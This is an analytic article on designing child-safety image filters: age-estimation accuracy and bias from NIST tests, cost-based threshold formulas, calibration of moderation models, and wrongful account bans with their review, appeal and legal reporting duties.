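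How cautious the trigger should be depends on what happens when it fires. In ChatGPT, an adult whom the classifier mistook for a child could not edit their own photograph at all. With a conditional threshold, the same mistake would affect only images that score between the lowered and normal thresholds. A designer can therefore accept many more false alarms from a trigger that lowers a threshold than from one that refuses the request. OpenAI's tuning seems better suited to a conditional threshold than to the refusals it was used for.

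### From Sora 2 to the current image generators

In September 2025, OpenAI extended its use of lowered thresholds to uploads with Sora 2. When its classifiers detected "a potential minor" in an uploaded image or video, every later generation based on that upload had to meet even tighter thresholds. This included uploads for cameos, the feature that let users put themselves in videos. OpenAI also applied separate, additional thresholds to users it believed were under 18, so Sora 2 had triggers based on both the content and the user.

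Attaching the flag to the upload means the system doesn't have to recognise the child again in every new video, where the face may be turned away or in shadow. But a mistake at upload affects every video made from that cameo. If the classifier had wrongly flagged a young-looking adult, the tighter thresholds would have applied to all of those videos, and if it had missed a child, the videos would have been checked without them.

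By March 2026, Sora users could animate photographs of family and friends if they confirmed that the people shown had consented. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), videos made from photographs of people had stricter guardrails than videos made with cameos (by then renamed characters), and images of "kids and young-looking persons" had stricter ones still. The wording is sensible because a classifier given only a face can estimate only how old the person looks. With this wording, flagging a 22-year-old who looks 16 is correct, whereas it would be a false alarm under a rule for people under 18.

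OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026. The Sora 2 system card gives error rates for nudity, violence, self-harm and other categories but doesn't report requests involving minors separately, so there is no public measure of how much harmful content the tighter thresholds caught or how much harmless content they blocked.

OpenAI's newer image generators use a different kind of filter. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), a reasoning model trained on the content policies checks both the inputs and the finished image. The card mentions "multiple evaluation stacks" for higher-risk categories around minors. Neither it nor the Images 2.0 card reports results for an under-18 classifier. The 4o table, from March 2025, is more recent than Sora's, but the design it describes has since changed.

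### How accurately software estimates age

Much better evidence on age comes from NIST, the US standards institute, which tests software that estimates age from a face. Its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used around eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The edition updated in August 2025 covers 33 algorithms.

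NIST uses "false positive" and "false negative" in the opposite sense from a content filter. Its tests imitate a shop that sells alcohol, so a "false positive" is a minor whom the software judges old enough to buy. For a trigger detector, that is a missed child. A "false negative" is an adult judged too young, which is a false alarm for the trigger.

The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age. On immigration office photographs of people aged 18 to 24, it ranged from 2.2 years for an algorithm from Regula to 5.9 years for the least accurate algorithm tested. Young children's ages are much easier to estimate, and the best algorithm was off by an average of about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. A trigger is therefore unlikely to mistake a toddler for an adult, and most of its difficult cases will be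 teenagers and young adults.

Photo quality also matters. An algorithm from Jumio had an average error of 3.4 years on the office photographs and 5.6 years on webcam pictures from border crossings, which often have poor lighting and turned heads. Regula's error rose only from 2.2 to 2.6 years.

An average error doesn't show how often software mistakes a minor for an adult. Rijo's *Explaining facial age estimation* (2026) cites a NIST mean error of 3.08 years, which could describe software that is usually about three years off or software that is usually right but occasionally ten years off. The second kind is more dangerous in a trigger. Regula's software judged 2.4% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, whereas the figure would be well under 1% if its errors followed a bell curve with an average size of 2.2 years.

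Errors also differ by sex. Thirty of the 33 algorithms missed girls aged 14 to 17 more often than boys at a cut-off of 25. The best algorithms also show this gap. Regula's missed 1.2% of the girls and 0.3% of the boys, and Yoti's newest algorithm in that edition missed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys.

NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. Regula's algorithm judged 9% of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa to be at least 25, compared with 1.3% of girls born in East Asia and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. The pattern varies by product. An algorithm from Dermalog did worst on Eastern European girls, missing 31% of them but only 7% of West African girls. Some groups are small (316 West African boys at age 17, for example), so differences of a few points may be chance, but these gaps are too large to be explained that way. A designer can't correct for bias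 with a general rule about which groups are hardest to judge, and has to measure the product they intend to use.

By May 2026, average errors and demographic gaps had both fallen among the latest algorithms in NIST's age estimation benchmark (Biometric Update, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*). In February, an algorithm from ROC achieved the lowest average error yet for South Asian women, 2.5 years (Biometric Update, *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*). There is still no single best product, because the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the demographic groups, the image resolution and the threshold (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*).

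These results probably overstate how well a trigger detector would work. The main test photographs are official pictures that each show one real person facing the camera, while a content filter must handle crowds, profiles, drawings and people whose faces are out of view. NIST (2026) also lists no countries in the Americas or western Europe for its regional groups.

### Safety margins around 18

If a trigger fires whenever the estimated age is below 18, it will miss many 17-year-olds, because overestimating their age by one year puts them at 18 or above. The usual remedy is to add a margin. Under a "Challenge 25" policy, a shop asks anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age, although the legal limit is 18. A trigger detector can likewise fire whenever the estimated age is below 25.

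Results from Hanaoka and colleagues for two algorithms, on the immigration office photographs, show how the trade-off works.

| | Regula, cut-off 25 | Regula, cut-off 28 | ROC (older version), cut-off 25 | ROC (older version), cut-off 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds missed | 2.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| 18-year-olds treated as minors | 96.0% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 96.3% |
| 20-year-olds treated as minors | 88.0% | 96.9% | 70.5% | 90.0% |
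| All adults aged 18 to 71 treated as minors | 12.6% | 19.0% | 9.9% | 15.7% |

Raising the cut-off from 25 to 28 reduces Regula's misses among 17-year-olds by about four-fifths, but it also brings another 6% of adults under the stricter rule. ROC's older algorithm needs a cut-off of 28 to miss as few 17-year-olds as Regula's does at 25, and it then flags 15.7% of adults instead of 12.6%. A more accurate estimator is valuable mainly because it allows a smaller margin.

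But better software can't remove most of these false alarms. NIST gave each year of age from 18 to 71 equal weight in the bottom row. Ages 18 to 24 are seven of those 54 years, or 13%, so an estimator that was never wrong would still flag 13% of adults at a cut-off of 25. Regula's 12.6% is almost the same, so the margin itself produces nearly all of the false alarms. A service whose pictures mostly show people in their early twenties would flag far more than 13%.

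Under Challenge 25, a 22-year-old who is asked for ID in a shop can show a driving licence and buy the beer. The person in a picture usually has no way to prove their age, and in a generated picture there is nobody to ask. Challenge 25 therefore has greater drawbacks in a content filter than in a shop, and a margin copied from age checks may be too wide if the trigger leads to a refusal.

A larger margin narrows the gap between the sexes, at least in percentage points. At a cut-off of 25, the share of girls that Yoti's algorithm missed was 4.8 points higher than the share of boys. At 28, it was 1.1 points higher.

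A trigger can estimate someone's age and compare it with the limit, or use a dedicated classifier that only determines whether they are over it. NIST let developers submit such classifiers, but none performed better than age estimation. Estimating an age also lets the designer move the cut-off without retraining.

It makes sense to start from the highest miss rate the designer will accept for 16- and 17-year-olds, find the cut-off that achieves it, and then see how many adults it flags. This should be done separately for each group. Regula's miss rate at a cut-off of 25 averages 2.4% but is 9% for West African girls, so a designer who wants every group below 3% needs a higher cut-off or a different product.

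### Which adults the trigger treats as minors

With a margin, the rule affects the youngest adults most. At a cut-off of 25, Regula's algorithm treats 96% of 18-year-olds as minors, including those who look their age. Older adults with youthful faces are the next most affected, and OpenAI names younger-looking adults as an example of people its classifier may wrongly flag.

OpenAI acknowledged in the Sora system card that age prediction models may systematically underestimate the age of people from certain racial groups. If they do, the filter would apply its stricter thresholds to adults in those groups more often than to other adults of the same age.

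When software overestimates a group's age, it applies the stricter rule to fewer of the group's adults but misses more of its minors. In NIST's figures, a newer ROC algorithm with a cut-off of 25 treated 99.8% of 18-year-old men born in Eastern Europe as minors, but only 77% of 18-year-old women born in West Africa, whose ages it tended to estimate as higher. For the same reason, it missed 18% of West African girls aged 17, compared with 0.3% of Eastern European boys.

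Men may be wrongly restricted more often than women. In the May 2026 results that Biometric Update reports, an algorithm from Entrust wrongly judged 12.8% of men too young, against 6.0% of women. This fits with most algorithms missing girls more often than boys, since software that estimates women and girls to be older will flag fewer adult women and miss more girls. A team that audits only complaints from adults would find the errors that affect men but miss those that affect girls, because a minor whom the trigger misses has no reason to complain and may not know that the picture exists.

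## Choosing how far to lower the threshold

Lowering the threshold when the trigger fires makes sense if harm is more likely then, or if a miss would do more damage. A designer can measure how common harm is, but has to judge how bad a miss would be.

The two reasons can also conflict. On most services, explicit images probably make up a smaller share of pictures of children than of pictures of adults. If so, the threshold should be higher when a child appears, judging by frequency alone. Lowering it is then justified only if the greater harm of missing an explicit image of a child outweighs the difference in frequency.

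### The threshold that costs imply

Suppose the base classifier returns a calibrated probability *p*, meaning that 20% of the items it scores at 0.20 really are harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a harmless item and C_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking an item costs (1 − *p*) · C_FP on average, and passing it costs *p* · C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when *p* · C_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) · C_FP, which rearranges to:

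**block if *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

A platform might judge that missing an explicit image of an adult is 4 times as bad as blocking a harmless picture. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If missing a sexual image of a child is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

If 1,000 images each have a 5% chance of breaking the rules, about 50 are harmful and 950 are not. Blocking them all causes a loss of 950 units. Passing them all causes a loss of 200 units if they show adults and 4,950 if they show children, so the filter should pass the images of adults and block the images of children.

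This reasoning is much older than content filters. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared the two errors of a statistical test to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. They argued that mathematics could be used to control the two risks, but that the investigator had to decide how to balance them. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied decision theory to machines that read printed characters, minimising expected loss under weights chosen in advance. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analysed machines that can also leave an input unclassified.

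The formula in its present form comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold, so a designer doesn't have to put a money value on either error. Costs can differ from item to item. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. A conditional threshold is a crude version of this idea, with only two levels of cost.

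Elkan warns against measuring different costs from different baselines, and proposes the decision-maker's position before the decision as the natural baseline. That baseline is too narrow for a content filter if the decision-maker is the company. A child in a picture is usually not a customer, so a company that counts only its own losses will leave out the harm to the child and set C_FN too low.

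The simple formula also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If a person reviews every blocked item, however, correct blocks cost as much to review as wrongful ones. If a review costs as much as a wrongful block, Elkan's general formula raises the threshold for images of children from 1% to 2%, because each block has become more expensive. Teams that can state their costs can use a tool in the Python library scikit-learn to search for the best threshold.

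### Adjusting for how common harm is

A probability that is calibrated on all traffic may be wrong for the items that set off the trigger. Elkan proved how to correct it when the base rate changes, and the result is simplest in terms of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*):

**new odds = old odds × (odds of harm among triggered items / odds of harm in all traffic)**

If 1% of all images are harmful, but the rate is 3% among images with a child, a score of 30% becomes about 57% for those images. If their rate is only 0.2%, the same score becomes about 8%.

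The correction assumes that pictures that set off the trigger differ from other pictures only in their base rate of harm. Harmless pictures of children would then have the same spread of scores as other harmless pictures, and likewise for harmful ones. This is doubtful for a nudity classifier, because holiday and bath-time photographs of children may score higher than other harmless pictures. Recalibrating the score on a sample of items that set off the trigger is safer.

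Bao-Gang Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, sets out a general decision rule in which the odds of harm and the cost ratio have the same effect. Multiplying either by 5 changes the decisions in exactly the same way. A designer can therefore combine the two reasons into one factor, *k*:

***k* = (change in the odds of harm) × (change in the cost ratio)**

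If harm is a tenth as common among pictures of children but a miss is 50 times as bad, *k* is 5. Recording the two numbers separately is still useful, because a team that recalibrates its scores on pictures of children has already accounted for how common harm is, and would count it twice by including it in the offset.

### Scores that are not probabilities

All of this requires calibrated scores, which many moderation models don't provide. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when the probabilities are overconfident. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. In tests reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the moderation model Qwen3Guard was among the best classifiers, but its confidence was less reliable than that of some others.

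In *Safety-Flag*, Yibo Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as text moderators and found that all six were overconfident. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant fitted to labelled data. The best constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

With a constant of 9.0, a reported probability of 99% becomes about 62%. Half of the items in Hu's benchmark were harmful, so this figure is still too high for ordinary traffic. If 1% of the traffic is harmful, Elkan's correction reduces the 62% to about 1.7%. Under the two thresholds above, a filter should pass this item if a miss is 4 times as bad as a wrongful block, and block it if 99 times as bad. A team that used the original 99% would block it in both cases.

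According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a score needs to be calibrated only at the threshold to support a decision, as long as higher scores mean higher risk. With a conditional threshold, the designer therefore has to know the probability of harm at two points: at the base threshold among ordinary items, and at the lowered threshold among items that set off the trigger.

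Lowering the threshold changes very few decisions for some models because nearly all their scores are close to zero or one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a moderation model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The model gave 99.8% of items a score of practically zero or one, so lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 could change at most 0.2% of its decisions. When Na limited false positives to 1% of harmless items, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own model, which gives a score without written reasoning, was well calibrated, with an average error of 4.3 percentage points before correction and 1.5 after.

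Na tested only one reasoning model of this kind, but the result is a reason to plot the scores before choosing an offset, especially now that OpenAI's image generators use a reasoning model as their filter. Other reasoning models don't provide access to the probabilities. For GPT-5.4-mini, the Safety-Flag benchmark could record only a verdict and the model's stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so the smallest offset is a whole point.

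### What an offset of 0.01 can mean

Stable Diffusion lowers its thresholds by 0.01, but its scores are similarities, not probabilities. A designer has to know how the scores are distributed to translate that offset into a change in the odds or in the weight given to each kind of error.

In a simple model of the translation, the scores of harmless and harmful items follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, but the mean for harmful items is higher by *D*. The midpoint between the two means is *m*.

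1. An item with score *s* is more likely to come from the harmful group than from the harmless group by a factor of exp[(*D*/σ²)(*s* − *m*)], before allowing for how common each group is.
2. The filter should block when this factor, multiplied by the odds of harm in the traffic and by C_FN/C_FP, exceeds 1.
3. Taking logarithms gives the best threshold: *m* − (σ²/*D*) ln(odds of harm × C_FN/C_FP).

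Multiplying the odds or the cost ratio by *k* therefore lowers the best threshold by

***d* = (σ²/*D*) ln *k***

In 1933, Neyman and Pearson derived the same kind of boundary for two bell curves with equal spread. A constant *k* also moves their boundary away from the midpoint.

This example assumes σ is 0.02 and *D* is 0.04, values chosen to make the arithmetic easy and not measured from Stable Diffusion. σ²/*D* is then 0.01, so an offset of 0.01 corresponds to a *k* of about 2.7. The table starts from a threshold at the midpoint.

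| Factor *k* | Offset | Harmful items missed | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2.7 | 0.010 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 10 | 0.023 | 1.6% | 56.0% |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.05% | 90.4% |

An offset of 0.01 cuts misses by more than half and nearly doubles false positives. If a miss is 100 times as bad when a child is present, and harm is equally common with or without a child, the formula gives an offset of 0.046. The filter would then block about 90% of harmless pictures of children, and few services would want to run it. With a classifier this weak, giving misses a very high weight when a child is present means blocking almost every picture of a child.

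With a better classifier, where σ is 0.01 instead of 0.02, a factor of 100 needs an offset of only 0.012, and the filter blocks about 20% of harmless items. An offset of 0.01 then corresponds to a *k* of about 55. The same offset can therefore change policy modestly for one classifier and drastically for another. Stable Diffusion lowers the thresholds for all 17 of its unsafe concepts by 0.01, so unless their scores are distributed alike, the rule is stricter for some concepts than for others.

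The effect of an offset also depends on the base threshold. The midpoint is the best base threshold only when the odds of harm multiplied by the cost ratio equal 1, for example when 1% of items are harmful and a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block. Most services would probably start higher, since few would accept blocking 15.9% of harmless items, as the midpoint does. From a base threshold 0.02 above the midpoint, an offset of 0.01 reduces misses from 50% to 30.9% and raises false positives from 2.3% to 6.7%.

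Real scores rarely form two bell curves. If the scores of harmful items have a wider spread than those of harmless ones, the best threshold no longer moves by a simple multiple of ln *k*. The formula is useful for a first estimate and for spotting an offset that is far too small or too large, but a designer should choose the final value from real scores.

### The break-even test

A more direct test needs no bell curves. Lowering the threshold changes the outcome only for items in the threshold band on which the trigger fires. Each harmful item in this group saves C_FN, and each harmless one costs C_FP. The change pays only if

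**harmful share of the band > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

This is the same fraction as in the cost-based threshold, applied to a group of items instead of one. It works even when the scores are not probabilities, because it needs only counts and a cost ratio. The hard part is estimating the harmful share, which requires a labelled sample from the band.

In the earlier example of 10,000 images, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 caught 12 more harmful images and blocked 297 more harmless ones. If the trigger had fired on all 309, 3.9% of the images in the band would be harmful. Lowering the threshold would be worthwhile if missing a harmful image were more than about 25 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

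An average over the whole band can hide a bad choice, though. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad, so the break-even share is about 2%, and the 309 images divide as follows:

| Part of the band | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 9 | 90 | 9.1% | 360 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 3 | 207 | 1.4% | −57 |
| Whole band | 12 | 297 | 3.9% | 303 |

The band as a whole meets the break-even share, but its lower half falls below it, so an offset of 0.10 is better than one of 0.20, though both are better than none. A designer should therefore lower the threshold in small steps and stop when the most recently added slice falls below the break-even share. The lower half contains only three harmful images, so a few different labels could reverse this result, and a real decision would need a much larger sample.

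By the same test, some reductions aren't worthwhile even when a miss is much worse than a wrongful block. In the bell-curve example, suppose 1% of the triggered items are harmful. If the threshold is lowered from the midpoint to 0.01 below it, only about 0.6% of the triggered items between those two points are harmful, so the reduction is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 160 times as bad as a wrongful block.

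### Fixed, per-category and graded offsets

A single fixed offset is easy to explain and test. It works well if the filter has one base classifier and the designer has checked what the offset means on that classifier's scale. If the filter covers several kinds of harm, using the same offset for all of them is hard to justify.

Two categories can need different offsets even with the same *k*. Suppose a designer wants a *k* of 10 for both sexual and violent content. With the assumed σ of 0.02 for sexual content, the offset is 0.023. If the violence scores have the same gap between means but a σ of 0.01, the offset is 0.006. The right *k* may also differ between categories. A news service might see much more value in a photograph of a child injured in a war than in a suggestive photograph of a child, and would choose a smaller *k* for violence.

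Per-category offsets require access to a score for each category. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a moderation system with an adjustable threshold on the model's probability that a text is unsafe. It contrasts this with Qwen3Guard, whose written labels don't allow continuous adjustment. *FlexGuard* (2026) scores the risk of a text from 0 to 100 and suggests cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose moderation. A trigger could lower such a filter's cut-off by 20 points, from moderate to strict. Because the ranges come from a written scoring guide, the designer can read what kind of content falls between the two cut-offs.

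When labelled examples are available, *FlexGuard* instead defaults to the cut-off with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. This is a poor way to choose the lowered threshold. F1 doesn't measure how bad a miss is, so the cut-off would be the same for images of adults and children if their scores and base rates were the same.

An offset can also grow with the trigger's score. Let *q* be the probability that a harmful item shows a child. Suppose a miss carries a loss of 99 units if the item shows a child and 4 if it doesn't, while a wrongful block carries a loss of 1. The expected loss from a miss is then 99*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which replaces C_FN in the formula. The next table compares this graded rule with a hard trigger that fires when *q* exceeds 0.50.

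| Probability of a child | Expected cost of a miss | Graded threshold | Threshold with a hard trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 13.5 | 6.9% | 20% |
| 0.49 | 50.6 | 1.9% | 20% |
| 0.51 | 52.5 | 1.9% | 1% |
| 1 | 99.0 | 1% | 1% |

Under the hard trigger, the threshold drops from 20% to 1% between two nearly identical items, because the rule treats a 49% chance of a child as no chance and a 51% chance as certainty. The graded rule gives both items a threshold of 1.9%. Most of its reduction happens at low probabilities, and even a 10% chance of a child lowers the threshold from 20% to 6.9%. An offset proportional to the trigger's score would therefore be too small for uncertain cases. In the bell-curve model, a 10% chance of a child justifies 38% of the full offset, and a 50% chance justifies 80%.

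If a designer keeps the hard trigger, the table supports a cut-off well below 0.50. At 0.49, the hard trigger's threshold is about ten times too high, which is a much larger mistake than at 0.51, where the threshold is about half what it should be.

Graded offsets need a calibrated trigger as well as a calibrated base classifier, and *q* has to be right for harmful items specifically, which a test on ordinary portraits can't establish. They are also harder to audit because each item has its own threshold. Two or three levels, such as "no sign of a child", "possibly a child" and "probably a child", would remove most of the error at the jump and still let a reviewer see which rule applied. That seems the best choice for most services unless they have enough labelled data to check a continuous rule.

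### Harms that people refuse to price

With a cost ratio of 99, the filter lets through one sexual image of a child rather than block 100 harmless pictures. Some people will object to the whole calculation, and one can reasonably hold that no number of spared users makes up for such an image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* acknowledges that absolute moral constraints of this kind may be hard to fit into the standard theory of expected utility.

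This view supports outright refusal, and some companies have adopted a version of it. Developers who use Google's Gemini models can adjust the thresholds for categories such as hate speech, but they can't turn off blocking for content that endangers children.

The usual reply is that no filter can identify harmful images with certainty. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise the same problem for absolute prohibitions in ethics. A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, possibly on purpose, and shooting the skier is the only way to save them. Someone who holds that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person still has to decide how sure they must be of the skier's guilt before shooting.

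A filter needs a threshold somewhere between zero, which would in practice block every picture, and certainty, which would block almost none. Setting a threshold *t* on a calibrated probability implies that missing a harmful picture is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That ratio is 99 for a threshold of 1% and 999 for a threshold of 0.1%. Limiting false positives instead of stating a ratio still implies one, because the limit determines a threshold.

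If the rule is to refuse every request that sets off the second detector, how well it works depends on how accurate that detector is. The classifier behind ChatGPT's refusal to edit photographs of children missed some children and mistook some adults for children. A more cautious cut-off would have missed fewer children but refused edits to more photographs of adults.

Smith and Jackson also identify a problem with using a threshold to rescue an absolute rule. Acts that are each acceptable on their own can be unacceptable in combination. Suppose a filter may pass an image only if the probability of harm is below 1%. If it passes 1,000 images that each have a 0.5% chance of being harmful, every decision follows the rule, but the chance that at least one of the images is harmful is above 99%. A threshold therefore cannot guarantee that no harmful image will ever appear on a large platform.

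Every working filter implies a cost ratio between misses and wrongful blocks, but a designer doesn't have to start by choosing one. The designer can just as legitimately set a maximum miss rate, find the threshold that achieves it, and then calculate the implied cost ratio as a check. Refusal is also consistent with the formula when a wrongful block does very little harm. For example, a service that gains almost nothing from letting strangers animate photographs of children has little reason to calculate an offset.

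Calculating the ratio of harms that an offset implies can also support the case for stricter protection. In the first bell-curve example, if harm is equally common among pictures of adults and children, an offset of 0.01 implies that missing a sexual image of a child is only 2.7 times as bad as missing an explicit image of an adult. Few people would defend that ratio if it were stated openly, but it is easy to overlook when the code contains only the number 0.01.

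## Deciding what happens to an item that is flagged

The harm from a wrong flag can range from a few seconds' delay to a damaged reputation, depending on what the system does next. When Stable Diffusion's checker blacks out a picture, the user can generate another. Refusing a prompt is a little worse, because the user may not know which words to change. Removing a post takes away something its author has already shared. Closing an account can destroy years of messages and photographs, and a report to the authorities can start a criminal investigation.

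The cost formula therefore gives each action its own threshold. With the earlier cost ratio of 99 for a sexual image of a child, the filter should block the image at a probability of 1%. But once the image is blocked, closing the account only prevents what the user might do next. If leaving a guilty user's account open does 100 units of harm and closing an innocent user's account does 300, the account should be closed only if the probability of guilt is above 75%.

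Meta (2026) describes a similar separation in a letter to US senator Chuck Grassley. It removes content that sexualises children whatever the reason for sharing it, but it may leave the account open if the intent doesn't seem malicious, for example if the user was trying to raise awareness of abuse.

### Why a flag in the threshold band is weaker evidence

The filter blocks some items only because the trigger fired. There are four steps to the argument that these items are weaker evidence against a user than items above the base threshold:

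1. A useful base classifier gives higher scores to items that are more likely to be harmful. Among items that set off the trigger, those in the band are therefore less likely to be harmful than those above it.
2. The trigger could make up for the lower score if harm were more common among the items that set it off. For pictures of children on an ordinary service, harm is probably less common.
3. The main reason for blocking these items is that a miss would be worse. That doesn't make the user any more likely to have done something wrong.
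4. The block depends on both detectors being right, whereas the filter would block an item above the base threshold whatever the trigger reported.

In the earlier example of 10,000 images, 45% of those above the base threshold were harmful, compared with 3.9% of those in the band. If the trigger fired on all of them, the filter should block both groups, because both exceed the 1% needed for blocking. Neither reaches the 75% needed for closing an account. Automatically closing accounts would affect about five innocent users for every four guilty ones above the base threshold, and about 25 for every guilty one in the band.

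A flag in the band can justify withholding an item, but it shouldn't count towards a penalty until a person has confirmed it. Repeated flags still need confirmation, because ten flagged pictures from one afternoon at the beach are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and parents who upload whole albums would collect the most flags.

A high base score doesn't confirm the age of the person pictured either. If the trigger misfires on an explicit picture of an adult, the service may be right to remove the picture but would be badly wrong to accuse the user of child exploitation. Someone needs to check that person's age before the service makes that accusation, whatever the score.

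Penalizing users of image generators requires even more caution, because the model made the picture. A harmless request can produce an image that the filter blocks, as happened with the swimsuit pictures of Donald Trump, so penalties should depend on what the user asked for or uploaded. The system also has to record which threshold an item crossed. Stable Diffusion's checker does not report this.

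### Two documented sets of errors

Neither of the following cases is known to involve a conditional threshold. They show what a wrong child-safety flag can cost.

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes a father in San Francisco, whom it calls Mark, who photographed an infection in his toddler's groin in February 2021. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. Mark's phone backed up the pictures to Google, where a classifier designed to find previously unknown abuse images flagged them. Google disabled his account two days after he took them, and he lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. Google also ran his phone service, so he lost his number and could no longer receive the security codes he needed to log in to other accounts.

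The police obtained a warrant for everything in Mark's account, including his searches and location history. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" but couldn't reach Mark, because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account. A father in Houston, who had photographed his son at a paediatrician's request, had almost the same experience that week. The police cleared him too, but he didn't get his account back.

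According to The New York Times, a human moderator would have looked at the pictures before Google reported them. Google said its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness. It also said that a search of Mark's account, prompted by the first flag, had turned up a second problem, a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like a family morning with his wife and son. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised Google for looking through his entire collection of family photographs. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022), but that figure doesn't show how many closures were mistaken.

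The Instagram cases involve more people, but less is known about what went wrong. BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that by August 2025, more than 500 people had contacted the BBC about bans by Meta, many of them for supposed child exploitation. One was a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored his account at the end of July with an apology, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him.

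A 21-year-old woman from Texas lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks. Instagram never told her which post caused this. She wondered whether it was a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops, because they look a little younger than they are. That would be a typical trigger error, but it is only her guess. Her account came back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with Meta.

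*Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules* (Muffett, 2025), a repost of an earlier BBC story, describes a man from Aberdeen who appealed on the day of his suspension and then permanently lost his Facebook and Messenger accounts too. A US television report in the AI Incident Database describes a paediatric intensive care nurse whose account Instagram disabled under the same policy. Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. People who contact journalists are not a random sample, so these cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. However, several people got their accounts back only after a journalist asked, which suggests that the appeals process was failing.

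### Review and appeal

Human review did not prevent the errors in Mark's and Ryan's cases. A reviewer who sees only a picture and an automated flag may simply accept the flag. It would probably help if reviewers judged the person's age and the content before seeing either score, and if a different person handled the appeal.

An appeal also has to let the user add context. A message from a doctor's office would have explained Mark's photographs better than any closer look at them. To add context, users need to know which item was flagged. A date and a short description would be enough, without returning the picture. The provider should also reopen the case if the police clear the user. In a public comment to the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, one person complains that automated appeals keep returning the same confirmation.

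The strongest argument for acting before review is that an abuser could use the delay to share more material or delete evidence. A temporary suspension deals with most of that risk, and the service can reverse it. The service can also limit the suspension to sharing, so the user keeps their email and phone number during the review.

Review means that strangers look at private family pictures and staff see distressing material. An image generator can often avoid both problems for items in the band by withholding the picture and taking no further action.

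### What US law requires

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) "as soon as reasonably possible" after they obtain "actual knowledge" of it. In 2024, Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement. Companies may also report offences that seem planned or imminent. The U.S. Code does not require them to scan for any of this.

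The 2024 law also raised the maximum fine for knowingly failing to report. For companies with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first failure and from $300,000 to $1 million for later ones. For smaller companies, the maximums are now $600,000 and $850,000. Companies must now preserve what they report for a year instead of 90 days. But the law leaves most of a report's contents, such as the suspect's identity and location, to the company's "sole discretion".

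A reviewer who recognises abuse clearly has actual knowledge of it, but a score in the threshold band seems a poor basis for claiming such knowledge. A lawyer would need to advise on whether a very high score is enough without review. A company should have its reporting process ready before it sets up a review queue, because the first confirmed case creates a duty to report.

### The volume and quality of reports

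NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. The total fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but Souras, testifying for NCMEC, explains that Meta had begun bundling reports of the same viral material. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much abuse there is.

More than 10% of companies' reports in 2025 lacked the information needed to locate the offence. Police often can't act on such a report even if it is accurate. Over 90% of xAI's reports were initially unusable because they contained too little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The company later resubmitted them with more detail.

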